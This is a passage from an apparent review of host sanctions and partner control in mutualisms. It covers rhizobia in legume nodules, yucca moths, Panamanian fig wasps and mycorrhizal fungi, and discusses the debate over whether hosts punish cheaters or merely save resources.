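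The result depends on how much of the nodule the cheater fills. If it fills a tenth, the output is 90% of the maximum and each of its cells receives 0.54, well above the 0.4 that an honest strain nets alone. If it fills nine tenths, each cell receives only 0.06. In this example, the cheater breaks even with a lone honest strain when it fills one third of the nodule. A cheater does best per cell when its share is small, but it then leaves few descendants from any one nodule and would have to cheat in many nodules to leave more.

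Real peas may be stricter than this. A nodule one-third filled by the non-fixer should deliver about as much nitrogen as a nodule of the 67% strain, and peas cut that strain back when they have better nodules. Underwood and colleagues conclude that hiding is not a good way to evade sanctions once the poor strain makes up a significant part of the nodule. That is plausible, but most of their evidence is averaged over all the mixed nodules. At 35 days, some mixed nodules looked entirely healthy and others were breaking down. Comparing each nodule's condition with the proportion of non-fixers in it would show whether that proportion explains the difference.

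The conclusion also relies on evidence from bacteroids, which leave no descendants. At 28 days, mixed nodules contained about as many undifferentiated bacteria as nodules of the good strain did. Hiding in a mixed nodule brings little benefit only if those bacteria later die off, as they do in other sanctioned nodules, and nobody has yet followed mixed nodules long enough to find out.

### Evidence for sanctions inside the nodule

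Other legumes seem able to penalise individual cells. Underwood and colleagues cite work by Regus and colleagues (2017) on *Lotus japonicus* and the wild legume *Acmispon strigosus*, and by Daubech and colleagues (2017) on *Mimosa pudica*, in which plant cells that housed an ineffective strain aged early. Bacteroids in all three species can resume free living and reproduce, so the ineffective strain loses potential descendants when the plant cell dies. Pea bacteroids cannot reproduce, so the same response in peas would not have this effect.

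This difference may explain part of the conflict, but soybeans only partly fit this explanation. Their bacteroids can reproduce too, yet Agtuca and colleagues (2020) found no significant metabolic difference between the sectors of a mixed soybean nodule. However, they measured chemistry while the other teams measured ageing, so soybean cells in the two sectors might still die at different times.

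Host species and parent strain cannot explain the disagreement with Wendlandt and colleagues, who also used peas and strains from the same parent. They photographed whole root systems under fluorescent light and measured the area of each strain's colour in 1,040 mixed nodules. On plants without aphids, the fixing strain occupied 39% more area in a mixed nodule than the non-fixing strain. On plants exposed to aphids for three days about two weeks before harvest, the two strains occupied indistinguishable areas in mixed nodules, whether or not the aphids carried a virus.

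Plants still imposed sanctions between nodules when exposed to aphids. Across the plants that received both strains, nodules holding only the good strain were about twice as large as those holding only the non-fixer, and they were significantly larger in every aphid treatment. Wendlandt and colleagues suggest that defence against insects interferes with the finer control inside nodules. Among 20 plants exposed to the virus, those with stricter sanctions inside their nodules accumulated more of it. This is consistent with a trade-off between sanctions and defence, but the correlation was only just significant and does not show whether the sanctions affected the virus or the virus affected the sanctions.

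The choice of mutant is probably the most important difference between the two pea studies. Wendlandt and colleagues used a non-fixing strain without the protein that imports the small organic acids bacteroids mainly feed on. This strain can live on other compounds, and it reaches normal densities in a nodule of its own. But when it shares a nodule with a fixing strain that can also use the acids, it might become less abundant even if the plant doesn't respond. The fixing strain's advantage would also shrink if aphids reduced the supply of those acids. Underwood and colleagues avoided this problem by using a mutant that lacked only a working nitrogenase.

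The two studies also used different measures. Wendlandt and colleagues measured the area each strain filled, which can depend on the stain. In an earlier pea study, *Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis*, the good strain appeared to fill 31% of a mixed nodule with one stain and 75% with another. Wendlandt and colleagues guarded against this by swapping the colours between plants, but area is still a weak guide to reproduction. Across 65 nodules they cultured, size accounted for only about 14% of the variation in the logarithm of the number of live bacteria. Underwood and colleagues used a cytometer and always labelled the good strain red and the non-fixer green, so a difference in how well the cytometer detects each colour could have hidden a real difference between the strains or created a false one.

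Their software could also count two touching nodules as one mixed nodule, which would make a difference between nodules look like a difference within one. But this error should have produced the same pattern on plants with aphids, and it disappeared there, so the error is unlikely to be the main explanation.

Sample size and timing may also matter, because Wendlandt and colleagues had many more mixed nodules and harvested them about two weeks later. Together these differences could explain the whole conflict, but no experiment has shown that they do. A good test would use the nitrogenase mutant, swap the colours, and count the undifferentiated bacteria at six and eight weeks.

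### More strains, stronger discrimination

Steidinger (2015), in *Host discrimination in modular mutualisms*, modelled hosts that can discriminate only between modules, the structures that house their partners. Steidinger and Bever (2016) developed the model in a paper of the same title, counting both legume nodules and whole fig inflorescences as modules. Cheaters tend to outcompete good partners within a mixed module, so good partners can win only if the host prefers better modules. The more partners share a module, the stronger that preference has to be.

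To see why, using the invented numbers, suppose that every nodule has two equal founders and that half of all founders are idle. A working strain nets 0.4 beside another worker and 0.1 beside an idler, an average of 0.25. An idle strain nets 0.3 beside a worker and nothing beside another idler, an average of 0.15. Working therefore yields 0.1 more on average, although the idler does better in every mixed nodule. With n founders, working raises a strain's own supplies by only 0.6/n but still uses up 0.2, so the strain gains nothing by working when there are three founders and loses 0.05 when there are four. For working to be the better strategy among four founders, the plant would have to raise the difference in supplies between the best and worst nodules from 0.6 to more than 0.8, and among ten, to more than 2.

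Steidinger also found that cheaters and good partners can coexist on one host only if the preferential supply levels off as good partners fill the module. Suppose that each of a nodule's two occupants earns 0.5 if one of them works and 0.6 if both do. Working then adds 0.5 beside an idler, which is more than its cost, but only 0.1 beside another worker, which is less. Each type does better when it is rare, and the population settles at three quarters workers.

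The pea data tentatively suggest the opposite shape, because mixed nodules had bacteroid numbers much closer to the non-fixer's than to the good strain's. If supplies follow the same pattern, each occupant of a nodule where only half the bacteria fix nitrogen might receive 0.05 instead of 0.5. Fixing nitrogen would then benefit a strain only where more than 30% of founders already do it. Good strains would persist where they were common but fail to spread where they were rare.

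A host can also reduce the number of founders in each nodule, which has the same effect as discriminating more strongly. Chomicki, Werner and colleagues (2020), in *Compartmentalization drives the evolution of symbiotic cooperation*, argue that hosts across the tree of life have evolved structures that separate their symbionts. *Hosts winnow symbionts with multiple layers of absolute and conditional discrimination mechanisms* raises the possibility that hosts combine several imperfect filters, some before infection and some after it. Before infection, peas cannot filter out a mutant that gives the same signals as its parent, but most of their nodules seem to have a single founder. If 30% have two, as estimated above, and supplies are proportional to output, the difference in supplies needed to make fixation advantageous rises only from 0.2 to about 0.24.

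## Yucca moths, fig wasps and the dispute over punishment

Besides legumes, the textbook examples of host sanctions are yuccas and figs, whose pollinators raise their young on the plant's seeds. A female yucca moth gathers pollen with tentacle-like mouthparts and flies to another flower, where she lays eggs and deposits the pollen. Her larvae then eat some of the developing seeds, destroying between less than 1% and about 20% of the viable ones, depending on the species and population.

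A fig is a hollow flower head lined with hundreds of tiny flowers. One or more female wasps, called foundresses, crawl inside, pollinate the flowers, lay their eggs and die there. In about half of all fig species, seeds and wasps develop in the same fig. In those species, each flower produces either one seed or one wasp, so every additional larva takes the place of a seed (Jandér and Herre 2010, *Host sanctions and pollinator cheating in the fig tree–fig wasp mutualism*). The tree still needs some larvae, because the young females carry its pollen to other trees.

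Both insects can take more than they give, either by laying too many eggs or by laying eggs without pollinating.

### Yuccas that shed their flowers

Olle Pellmyr and Chad Huth reported in 1994 that a yucca was more likely to keep a flower the fewer eggs it carried and the more often a moth had pollinated it. When a yucca sheds a flower, the larvae inside die. Their abstract, reproduced in SciSpace's collection of work on the moth genus *Tegeticula*, concludes that this selective shedding can explain why the interaction is stable and may help explain why yucca moths evolved to pollinate actively.

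Shedding flowers can hold egg numbers down. Suppose a plant keeps half of the flowers with four eggs but only a tenth of those with ten. A moth that lays four eggs in a flower can expect two surviving larvae from it, while a moth that lays ten can expect one. The moth that lays more eggs per flower therefore leaves fewer descendants, even though nothing stops her from laying them.

The plant seems to react to damage rather than to the eggs. According to Segraves (2003), yuccas shed flowers when egg-laying injures the ovules, the parts that become seeds. A moth that lays her eggs shallowly, without injuring the ovules, avoids this response. Her larvae still eat seeds later, after the plant has committed resources to the fruit.

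### Employers, workers and plants

In 2010, the economist Glen Weyl and colleagues questioned whether any of this amounted to punishment. Weyl drew on a standard problem in economics, the principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) pays another (the agent) to do work whose effort the principal cannot fully see. An employer sees the month's sales but not how hard the salesman tried. If the salesman's pay is the same whatever happens, he has little reason to try, so the employer has to tie it to something she can observe. Contract theory, a branch of economics, studies which terms give the agent a reason to work and what those terms cost the principal.

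In the biological version, the host is the principal and the symbiont is the agent. A yucca cannot observe a moth's behavior directly, but the seeds and damaged ovules roughly reflect it. The moth's reward is surviving larvae, and how many survive depends on whether the plant then keeps or drops the flower.

A host might cut off a poor performer for two different reasons. Under partner fidelity feedback, the host does whatever is best for its own future growth and reproduction, regardless of the effect on the symbiont. It sheds a damaged part when keeping it would do the host more harm than shedding it and losing whatever it would still have contributed. Under host sanctions, as Weyl and colleagues use the term, the host infers how the symbiont behaved and punishes it, even though doing so harms the host.

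To use invented numbers again, suppose a yucca uses 0.3 units of resources to ripen a fruit and an undamaged flower returns the equivalent of 1 unit. A flower full of eggs might return 0.2. Shedding it leaves the plant 0.1 better off, so a plant that shed flowers only when it benefited directly would shed this one, and the moth would lose her brood as a side effect. A flower with a moderate load might return 0.5. Keeping it brings the plant a net 0.2, so only a plant that punished moths would shed it. The two theories make the same prediction about the worst flowers and differ only about those that are poor but still worth keeping.

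Such flowers are harder to identify than the example suggests. If the plant has sugar for only one more fruit, and another flower would return 0.8, the plant loses nothing by shedding the flower worth 0.5. To show that a plant harmed itself by punishing a moth, a researcher has to know what else the plant could have done with the sugar.

Punishment that leaves the punisher worse off raises the problem of commitment. An employer who threatens to fire a lazy but still profitable worker has a reason to relent, and a worker who expects her to relent will ignore the threat. A plant's genes could commit it to shedding a flower that holds too many eggs, whether or not shedding benefits the plant. But a moth cannot learn of the threat and change her behavior, so shedding can deter moths only in the sense that those that tend to lay too many eggs in a flower leave fewer descendants over generations.

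In the 2010 paper's coevolutionary model, natural selection is unlikely to produce host sanctions in a population that has none. The first plant that punishes loses 0.2 on every moderately loaded flower that its neighbours would have kept. Its punishment makes the next generation of moths very slightly more restrained, but those moths visit every yucca in the area, so the punisher benefits no more than its neighbours do. It therefore leaves fewer offspring than they do, and the trait disappears before it is common enough to change the moths much.

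Partner fidelity feedback does not face this obstacle, because a plant that sheds worthless flowers benefits immediately. Weyl and colleagues conclude that feedback can stabilise mutualisms even when each generation of hosts acquires new partners from its surroundings. They find the published data on yuccas and legumes consistent with feedback but not with sanctions. They also suggest that feedback helps explain why punishment is far from universal in nature.

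They favour the explanation that a plant responds to a flower riddled with eggs as it would to any other damaged flower. Plants commonly reduce or withdraw investment in affected shoots, flowers and roots, or drop them altogether, after physical damage or when resources run short. Similarly, in the Harvard Gazette's account, a good symbiont draws the kind of investment that a plant would make in a newly available resource, such as a patch of sunlight. Archetti and colleagues also consider it simplest to treat host traits that selectively punish bad symbionts as pre-adaptations, traits that evolved for another purpose and turned out to have this effect.

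### The letters of 2011

Kiers and Denison, whose soybean experiments were among the data in question, replied the next year in a letter written with Atsushi Kawakita and Allen Herre. They mainly objected that Weyl and colleagues had misread the literature by equating sanctions with costly punishment, and had then based an unrealistic model on that mistake. Weyl, Frederickson and colleagues (2011) answered the objections one by one in *Reply to Kiers et al*.

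One objection was that the model assumed a single agent, whereas many symbionts usually share a host. Weyl and colleagues answered that the result still holds with many agents, provided that the host can react differently to each. Plants can often do this because they consist of modules such as flowers and nodules. It is harder when good and bad symbionts occupy the same module, as when several moths lay eggs in one yucca flower. Weyl and colleagues argued that if a single cheating moth does enough damage to make the plant shed the flower, cheaters are still reliably exposed, and a restrained moth keeps her brood as long as she has not laid beside a cheater. How much she benefits from restraint therefore depends on how often she shares a flower with a cheater, which has to be measured.

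Kiers and colleagues also argued that a host's response efficiently distributes resources among partners that differ in what they contribute, and that its effects on the partners' fitness are side effects. Weyl and colleagues agreed and wrote that this was what they had meant by partner fidelity feedback, so the two sides were using different names for the same process.

They disagreed more sharply about legumes. Weyl and colleagues maintained that a plant managing its own resources should shut down nodules when the rhizobia stop fixing nitrogen, and also when it can get nitrogen from the soil using fewer resources, even though the rhizobia at first keep working in the second case. The *Medicago* nodules that Chen and colleagues later examined did decline in both situations. This fits the prediction, but a plant that had also evolved to penalise cheaters could still save resources by shutting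 down nodules when fertilised. Weyl and colleagues also noted that the argon experiment assumes soybeans cannot sense nitrogen gas. If they can, the experiment might show how roots respond to air that is short of nitrogen rather than how they treat idle bacteria. Weyl and colleagues offered no evidence that soybeans can sense the gas.

Their most useful point was that an experiment cannot decide between the two theories just by showing that cheaters lose offspring because of the host's response. Both theories require poor performers to suffer, since cheating would otherwise spread.

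### A word, and a question of fact

Much of the dispute was about the meaning of "sanction". If a sanction need only lower the fitness of a poor performer, yuccas sanction their moths, however the habit arose. Under Weyl and colleagues' definition, yuccas sanction moths only if they give something up in order to punish them. Both usages are valid, but a reader who mixes them will wrongly conclude that the soybean experiments and the 2010 paper contradict each other.

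Agreeing on terms would not settle whether cheating partners ever changed how hosts respond, or whether hosts simply kept a general tendency to save resources. Frederickson, one of Weyl's co-authors, addressed this question in *Rethinking Mutualism Stability*, her 2013 review of yuccas, figs and legumes. She described three possible histories. Cheaters might have invaded and selected for hosts that discriminated against them. Hosts might have adapted to differences among partners that have nothing to do with cheating, such as those caused by the environment. Or the response might have existed before there were any cheaters, in which case the mutualism was stable from the start. She doubted the first history for all three plants because she thought cheaters were too uncommon to have exerted the necessary selection.

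Evidence of cheaters is limited. The review *互惠合作系统的非对称性和不确定性* ("Asymmetry and uncertainty in mutualistic systems") lists two species of yucca moth that have evolved into cheaters, but it marks as "not sure" whether individuals within the pollinating species vary in how much they cooperate. It finds no unequivocal case of a rhizobial cheater descended from a cooperative symbiont.

However, the rarity of cheaters is weaker evidence than it looks. An effective sanction would itself make cheaters rare, much as vaccination makes a disease rare. They may be rare now because hosts evolved to deal with them when they were common, or because cheating never got started. Evidence of adaptation would have to come from elsewhere. Besides the comparison with losses from other causes, researchers could look for hosts that shed parts even when keeping them would benefit the host more than using the resources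 elsewhere. They could also test whether, across related species, the response is stronger where partners have more opportunity to cheat, after allowing for differences in what the host saves. Figs allow this last comparison.

### When costly control can evolve

In Connor Sharp and Kevin Foster's 2022 model, presented in *Host control and the evolution of cooperation in host microbiomes*, hosts often evolve mechanisms that favour more cooperative symbionts over less cooperative ones, even though this control burdens the host. It uses host resources, such as those needed to maintain an immune system, and the host also loses some benefit because control reduces the number of symbionts.

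Whether hosts evolve control over their symbionts depends largely on how many symbiont generations pass within one host generation. If there is only one, control evolves only when the symbionts in a host are rather distantly related. Close relatives already share the benefits of helping, so the host has less to gain by intervening. If there are many, control evolves at every level of relatedness. Human gut bacteria are an extreme case, since they divide within hours and a human generation lasts about 30 years. Unless the host exerts control, the strains that help it least outgrow the rest in each bacterial generation. Control gives the more helpful strains the advantage, and the effect accumulates over generations.

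This probably explains much of the difference from Weyl's result. A host that controls its gut bacteria keeps the improved population for the rest of its life, but a yucca that punishes moths loses it, because the next generation leaves the fruit and flies to whichever yuccas are in flower. A long-lived yucca may meet some of their descendants, but so will its neighbours. The models are compatible because they describe hosts that differ in how much of the benefit from discipline comes back to them, which is the host's version of the problem of f in the opening calculation.

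Whether feedback is enough also depends on the number of partners. It was enough in the earlier model of a plant trading with one fungus, but Sharp and Foster found it insufficient in a host with many competing strains. Yuccas and figs fall between these cases because some insects have a flower or fig to themselves while others share one.

In Sharp and Foster's model, as in Foster's earlier one with Kokko, host control could collapse without a supply of uncooperative newcomers. In the standard version, these newcomers made up 5% of the symbionts that colonised each new generation of hosts. When Sharp and Foster added newcomers that were especially harmful to the host, selection for control became stronger. Defences that evolved against disease could therefore also control ordinary symbionts, which would be another pre-adaptation.

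The model's most demanding condition is that symbionts cannot escape host control. A host can respond only to a trait it can detect. Sharp and Foster first assumed that this trait was tied to cooperation, and the mutualism was stable. When they let the trait and cooperation evolve separately, the symbionts soon kept the trait but stopped helping. Control then no longer selected for cooperation, and both disappeared. Both returned when the tie was restored.

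Sharp and Foster looked for a tie of this kind in bacterial flagella, the whip-like tails that some bacteria use to swim. Swimming helps bacteria persist in the gut, but it also lets them reach and breach its lining. Vertebrates have an immune receptor, TLR5, that detects the protein that flagella are built from. In a set of 3,833 bacterial strains, lineages living in hosts had lost their flagella at a higher rate than those living elsewhere. Bacteria might avoid detection by altering the part of the protein that TLR5 binds, but that part also holds the flagellum together. Across 1,535 strains of 11 species that the receptor should recognise, they found only one change at the four most important positions. *Helicobacter pylori*, the stomach bacterium that causes ulcers, escapes detection, but it needed several compensating mutations to keep swimming.

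The link between egg number and shedding seems weaker in yuccas. Ovule damage reliably indicates the number of eggs only when moths lay deep enough to cause it, and the shallow-laying moth that Segraves describes does not. If she lays more eggs than the plant can tolerate, something other than shedding has to limit her.

### Six fig species in Panama

Jandér and Herre compared six fig species near the Panama Canal, all of which produce seeds and wasps in the same fig. In two of them, *Ficus maxima* and *F. insipida*, pollination is passive. Many large male flowers dust the young wasps with pollen as they leave, and the wasps carry it to the next fig. In the other four, *F. citrifolia*, *F. nymphaeifolia*, *F. obtusifolia* and *F. popenoei*, pollination is active. These figs make much less pollen, and the wasp has to seek out the male flowers, pack pollen into pockets on her thorax, and later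 use her front legs to place it on the next fig's flowers. An active pollinator can cheat by skipping any of these steps, while a passive one can hardly avoid pollinating.

To obtain wasps without pollen, Jandér and Herre opened nearly ripe figs before the female wasps had emerged from their flowers and removed all the male flowers. They then let one wasp, with or without pollen, into each experimental fig, which hung in a mesh bag to keep other insects out. Like the argon treatment of soybeans, removing the male flowers stopped normal partners from providing their service but probably saved them little effort.

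The two passively pollinated species dropped unpollinated figs no more often than pollinated ones, and as many wasps emerged from the unpollinated figs. All four actively pollinated species penalised wasps without pollen in two ways. They dropped unpollinated figs more often, which killed every larva inside, and fewer wasps developed in the unpollinated figs they kept. Jandér and Herre (2016) add that later work found the surviving offspring are often smaller and so less likely to reach a fig and breed.

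The severity varied greatly between species. In *F. citrifolia*, an unpollinated fig was only 2.8% as likely to mature as a pollinated one, and those that did mature produced 4.9% as many wasps. Multiplying these figures shows that a lone wasp without pollen had about 0.14% as many offspring as a normal wasp. In *F. popenoei*, the corresponding figures were 78% and 88%, so a lone wasp without pollen had about two thirds as many offspring as a normal wasp.

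Jandér and Herre also caught wild wasps and checked them for pollen under a microscope. All 2,151 passive pollinators carried it. Among more than 11,000 active pollinators, every species included some wasps without pollen, and these were more common in figs with weaker sanctions. About 5% of wasps lacked pollen in *F. popenoei*, 1% in *F. obtusifolia*, and 0.3% in each of the two species with the strongest sanctions. The correlation between sanction strength and the share of wasps without pollen was −0.996 on a logarithmic scale, and it hardly changed when Jandér and Herre allowed for how closely the wasps are related.

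A correlation that strong would be remarkable in a large sample, but this one has only four points, and *F. popenoei* lies far from the other three. The outlier is a little more convincing because *F. popenoei* has two pollinating wasp species that look alike but are not each other's closest relatives. Both include wasps that carry no pollen, so this behaviour may have become common on *F. popenoei* twice.

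It is also uncertain whether these wasps are cheaters. Jandér and Herre call them that, but they did not know whether a wasp inherits the habit from her mother or gains anything by it. A wasp that found no pollen through bad luck is ineffective rather than a cheater, and selection cannot act on bad luck. Rearing the daughters of wild wasps that carried no pollen, and checking whether they also fail to collect it, would help show whether the habit is inherited.

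The comparison bears on the dispute over punishment because it shows that fig trees do not automatically drop figs without seeds. All six species dropped every fig that neither a wasp nor pollen had entered, but the passively pollinated species kept unpollinated figs that contained larvae. The actively pollinated species therefore seem to have extended a general habit of shedding useless figs to those that contain larvae but no seeds. Jandér and Herre suspected this too, describing the sanctions as a modification of the way plants in general abort unpollinated flowers. But they thought the immediate reason was to direct resources to the most profitable figs, which is close to what Weyl and colleagues would say.

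The two passively pollinated species also belong to the same old branch of the fig family tree, so they are close to a single observation. They differ from the other four in many ways besides the behaviour of their wasps. An evolved defence against cheating would produce the pattern, but so might some other difference in what a seedless fig is worth to the tree.

A fig species with separate sexes allows a better test of what a tree gains by aborting unpollinated figs. In *Ficus hispida*, female trees produce only seeds, while wasps and pollen come only from male trees. Wasps enter figs of both kinds but can breed only in the male ones. *Differential deployment of sanctioning mechanisms* reports that female trees aborted about 90% of the figs that only wasps without pollen had entered, and male trees about 40%. The female trees' higher abortion rate could not deter cheating, because a wasp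 in a female fig leaves no offspring whatever the tree does.

The tree's own interest explains this easily. A female fig without pollen will contain no seeds and is no use to the tree, but a male fig without pollen can still raise wasps that carry the tree's pollen away. The difference is the best evidence in either pollination system that plants respond this way to save resources. The male trees' 40% is harder to explain, because some of those figs could presumably have released useful wasps. If ripening them would have benefited the tree more than putting the same resources into its other figs, that would suggest the tree was punishing wasps to its own detriment, which Weyl and colleagues thought unlikely.

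### Two wasps in one fig

In these experiments a lone wasp faces the tree's full response, but many wild wasps share a fig. In *Precision of host sanctions in the fig tree–fig wasp mutualism*, Jandér, Herre and Simms (2012) put two wasps into each fig of *F. nymphaeifolia*, with pollen on both, on only one (mixed figs) or on neither. When the figs ripened, the team used genetic markers to match the offspring in 28 mixed figs to their mothers.

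The wasp without pollen did at least as well as the pollinator that shared her fig. The two mothers' shares of the offspring did not differ significantly on either tree, nor did the size of their offspring. A wasp without pollen also had significantly more offspring when she shared a fig with a pollinator than with another wasp without pollen. The tree had responded to the fig as a whole, so one wasp's pollination protected both wasps.

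This result also rules out, at least for this species, the simpler explanation that larvae in the earlier studies did badly in unpollinated figs merely because an unfertilised flower is poor food or a poor place to develop. If that were the reason, the offspring of the wasp without pollen would have suffered in the mixed figs too, and they did not. Pollen might have spread to the flowers where she laid her eggs, but Jandér and colleagues thought this unlikely. It is more probable that the tree sends more resources to a fig that contains seeds.

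It is less clear how much protection a single pollinator provides. On the tree with more data, pollinators had about as many offspring beside a wasp without pollen as beside another pollinator, which suggests that one pollinator was enough. On the other tree, they did better when both wasps pollinated, but that comparison involved only nine figs. *Discriminative host sanctions in a fig-wasp mutualism* reports that in figs without pollen, the overall penalty grew with the number of cheats. In the same study, researchers introduced one wasp without pollen and, a day later, seven wasps that carried pollen but could not lay eggs. The first wasp's fitness fell between that of a pollinator and that of a cheat that got no such help. The response depended on whether and when pollen arrived, not on which wasp brought it.

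The attribution problem in mixed pea nodules also arises here, and it affects the Panamanian comparison. The table lists the sanction strength that Jandér and Herre measured, which is the fraction of her offspring that a lone wasp without pollen loses, and the share of wasps that are alone. The last column multiplies the two to give a rough average penalty for a wasp without pollen when such wasps are rare, assuming that any companion protects her completely.

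| Fig species | Sanction strength | Wasps alone in a fig | Wild wasps without pollen | Average penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *F. citrifolia* | 0.999 | 52% | 0.3% | 0.52 |
| *F. nymphaeifolia* | 0.84 | 24% | 0.3% | 0.20 |
| *F. obtusifolia* | 0.56 | 71% | 1.0% | 0.40 |
| *F. popenoei* | 0.33 | 7% | 5.0% | 0.02 |

The neat ordering no longer holds, because *F. nymphaeifolia* now has a lower average penalty than *F. obtusifolia* but fewer wasps without pollen. On the same logarithmic scale, the correlation weakens to about −0.84, which could easily be chance with four species. *F. popenoei* stands out even more than before.

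Active pollinators spend 2 to 5% of their time inside a fig depositing pollen. They do not usually run out of eggs before they die, so time spent pollinating probably means fewer eggs laid. If the loss is proportional, a wasp that skipped pollination would have a few per cent more offspring, plus any she gained by not collecting pollen. An average penalty of 20% or more far outweighs that gain, but a penalty of 2% does not, so wasps in *F. popenoei* may benefit from cheating while it is rare.

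Cheating would bring less benefit as it spread, because more cheats would share a fig only with other cheats. If every shared fig held exactly two foundresses, the average penalty in *F. popenoei* would rise from about 2% to nearly 4% once 5% of wasps lacked pollen. That is within the range of what a wasp loses by pollinating. Jandér and colleagues expected such a balance if pollinating reduces a wasp's reproduction, with free riders spreading until the penalties cancel their gains. The agreement may be a coincidence, since the comparison uses time as a stand-in for offspring and assumes that cheating is inherited, which nobody has shown.

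## Plants and fungi trading carbon for phosphorus

Arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi have more freedom than fig wasps or rhizobia. A fig wasp dies inside the fig she enters, and a rhizobium stays in its nodule until the nodule breaks down, so neither can move to another plant if its host cuts it off. The fungi live partly in roots and partly in the soil. A plant usually hosts several species of them, and a single fungus can connect to several plants through its threads, called hyphae, so both sides can favour some partners over others.

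The partnership is more than 400 million years old, and about 71% of vascular plant species form it (Weber, Bascompte and colleagues, 2024, *Plant choice between arbuscular mycorrhizal fungal species*). The fungus collects phosphorus, and some nitrogen, from parts of the soil that roots cannot reach. In return, the plant supplies sugars and fats, which take 2 to 20% of the carbon it fixes. Much of the exchange happens at arbuscules, tree-like structures the fungi grow inside root cells (Merckx, 2026, *Partial mycoheterotrophy*).

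Plants can also absorb phosphorus through their own roots, but the fungi can get carbon only from plants, although they don't depend on any particular one. The fungi even seem to lack genes for making fatty acids (Duan, Jin and colleagues, 2025, *Mechanisms of cooperation in the plants-arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi-bacteria continuum*).

Having many partners makes cheating harder to punish because, as Kiers and van der Heijden (2006) pointed out in *Mutualistic Stability in the Arbuscular Mycorrhizal Symbiosis*, a cheater cut off by one partner can carry on with the others. But a biological market needs many partners on both sides. If a plant sends its carbon to whichever fungus supplies the most phosphorus, a fungus that supplies less receives less carbon without anyone punishing it.

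### Rewards in both directions

*Reciprocal rewards stabilize cooperation in the mycorrhizal symbiosis* (Kiers, Duhamel and colleagues, 2011) tested whether plants and fungi reward their better partners. The study used *Medicago truncatula* and three closely related fungi: *Glomus intraradices*, which passes phosphorus on readily, and *G. aggregatum* and *G. custos*, which pass on less.

In the experiments described in MykoWeb's *Fair Trade Fungi*, the plants first grew in air containing carbon-13, a heavier form of carbon that they build into sugar like any other. The team then extracted RNA from the colonised roots. RNA differs between species, so they could separate it by fungus and measure how much of the heavy carbon each fungus had received. *G. intraradices* had received the most. This was true even when the fungi shared a single root, according to Discover Magazine's *The world's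 biggest market (and it's underground)*.

That result alone does not show that the plant was responding to phosphorus, because *G. intraradices* might just be better at drawing sugar out of roots. The team therefore varied the phosphorus supply within each species. They grew fungi and pieces of living root in separate compartments of a Petri dish, gave phosphate to only some of the fungi, and let the fungi connect to the roots. *G. intraradices* received significantly more carbon when it had phosphate to pass on. For *G. aggregatum*, having phosphate made no significant difference.

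The reverse test connected each fungus to two sets of roots, one of which had been grown with extra sugar. Both fungal species delivered more phosphorus to the roots with extra sugar.

The two species stored phosphorus in different forms inside the root. Fungi store phosphate by linking it into chains. A plant can readily use phosphate from short chains, but only the fungus can use phosphate from long ones. *G. intraradices* held more of its phosphate in short chains, and *G. aggregatum* held more in long ones. Biologists call storage in long chains hoarding. A hoarding fungus can have plenty of phosphorus within a few thousandths of a millimetre of the plant's cells and still supply very little of it.

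Comparing the two fungi also helps to rule out one explanation of the carbon results. If a fungus with more phosphate received more carbon only because it grew faster and used more sugar, this should have happened in both species. It happened only in the species that passed the phosphate on. But the species may differ in other ways, and *G. aggregatum*, the hoarder, might just grow less in response to phosphate.

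Kiers and colleagues conclude that the plant and the fungus each control the other, and that the fungus, unlike the symbiont in many other mutualisms, cannot be "enslaved". The experiments show that returns go to the partner that gave more, which keeps f high in the opening calculation. They are weaker evidence that either side compares its partners, because feedback within each patch of root, as in Bull's example, could have the same effect.

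### How sharply plants discriminate

The dish experiments used roots without leaves, fed from the medium. *Reciprocal exchange of limiting resources*, a conference abstract, reports a test on whole plants of *Allium vineale*, a wild relative of garlic. The researchers divided each plant's roots between two pots, one with a beneficial fungus and the other with a poor one. They labelled the phosphorus in each pot with a different radioactive isotope and the plant's carbon with a third, so they could track the phosphorus each fungus supplied and the carbon it received at the same time.

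The plant favored the better fungus, sending it about three times as much carbon as the poor one, but the better fungus delivered about 40 times as much phosphorus. The poor fungus therefore received about 13 times as much carbon for each unit of phosphorus it supplied. The true ratio may be lower, because the researchers measured carbon in the roots, which includes carbon the roots kept.

Whether a fungus benefits from generosity at those rates depends on how much it needs the phosphorus itself. Three times the carbon is an excellent return if the fungus has more phosphorus than it can use, but if it could have used that phosphorus to grow, a less generous fungus may do better. Ji and Bever (2016), in *Plant preferential allocation and fungal reward decline with soil phosphorus*, used the same method and found that both the plant's preference and the fungus's reward weakened as soil phosphorus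 increased.

Weber and colleagues tested how general this preference is. They grew two grasses, red clover, and a plantain, each with three of six fungal species, singly or in pairs. A barrier divided each root system in half. On each side, a fine mesh let hyphae but not roots into a compartment containing labelled phosphorus. Two weeks after adding the phosphorus, the team exposed the leaves to labelled carbon dioxide and later measured how much of the labelled carbon had reached each compartment.

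When plants had two fungi, the species that transferred more phosphorus also acquired more carbon, but it received less carbon per unit of phosphorus, as in *Allium*. Plants with a choice of fungi had more phosphorus in their shoots.

However, Weber and colleagues found only equivocal evidence within individual root systems that a plant favoured the better of its own two fungi. The pattern across species could arise without choice by the plant, if some fungi grow more and so exchange more of everything. The study had only 36 containers for 24 combinations of plants and fungi, so it could easily have missed a moderate preference.

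It also showed that plants hosting *Claroideoglomus claroideum* consistently contained more phosphorus than the labelled phosphorus would have predicted. A tracer measurement taken over about three weeks can evidently give a wrong estimate of what a fungus contributes over a plant's life. A plant that responded to what its fungi had delivered recently could make the same error.

### Moving and storing phosphorus

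If fungi trade in a market, they should also respond to changes in supply. Whiteside, Werner and colleagues (2019), in *Mycorrhizal Fungi Respond to Resource Inequality by Moving Phosphorus*, followed phosphorus through a living network by attaching it to quantum dots, tiny particles that glow in a colour set by their composition. They grew the fungus *Rhizophagus irregularis* on a carrot root in one compartment of a three-compartment dish, and its hyphae crossed into the other two. Together, those two compartments received the same amount of phosphorus in every dish, split 50:50, 70:30 or 90:10 and tagged with a different colour in each.

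After 60 days, the root had received the most phosphorus in the dishes with the 90:10 split, although every dish had the same total supply. The fungus also stored less phosphorus when the split was unequal. Phosphorus moved in both directions, but more went from the rich side to the poor side. The fungus grew more per unit of phosphorus delivered from the poor side, which Whiteside and colleagues interpret as a better exchange rate. They suggest that the fungus may move phosphorus to where demand is higher to get more in return.

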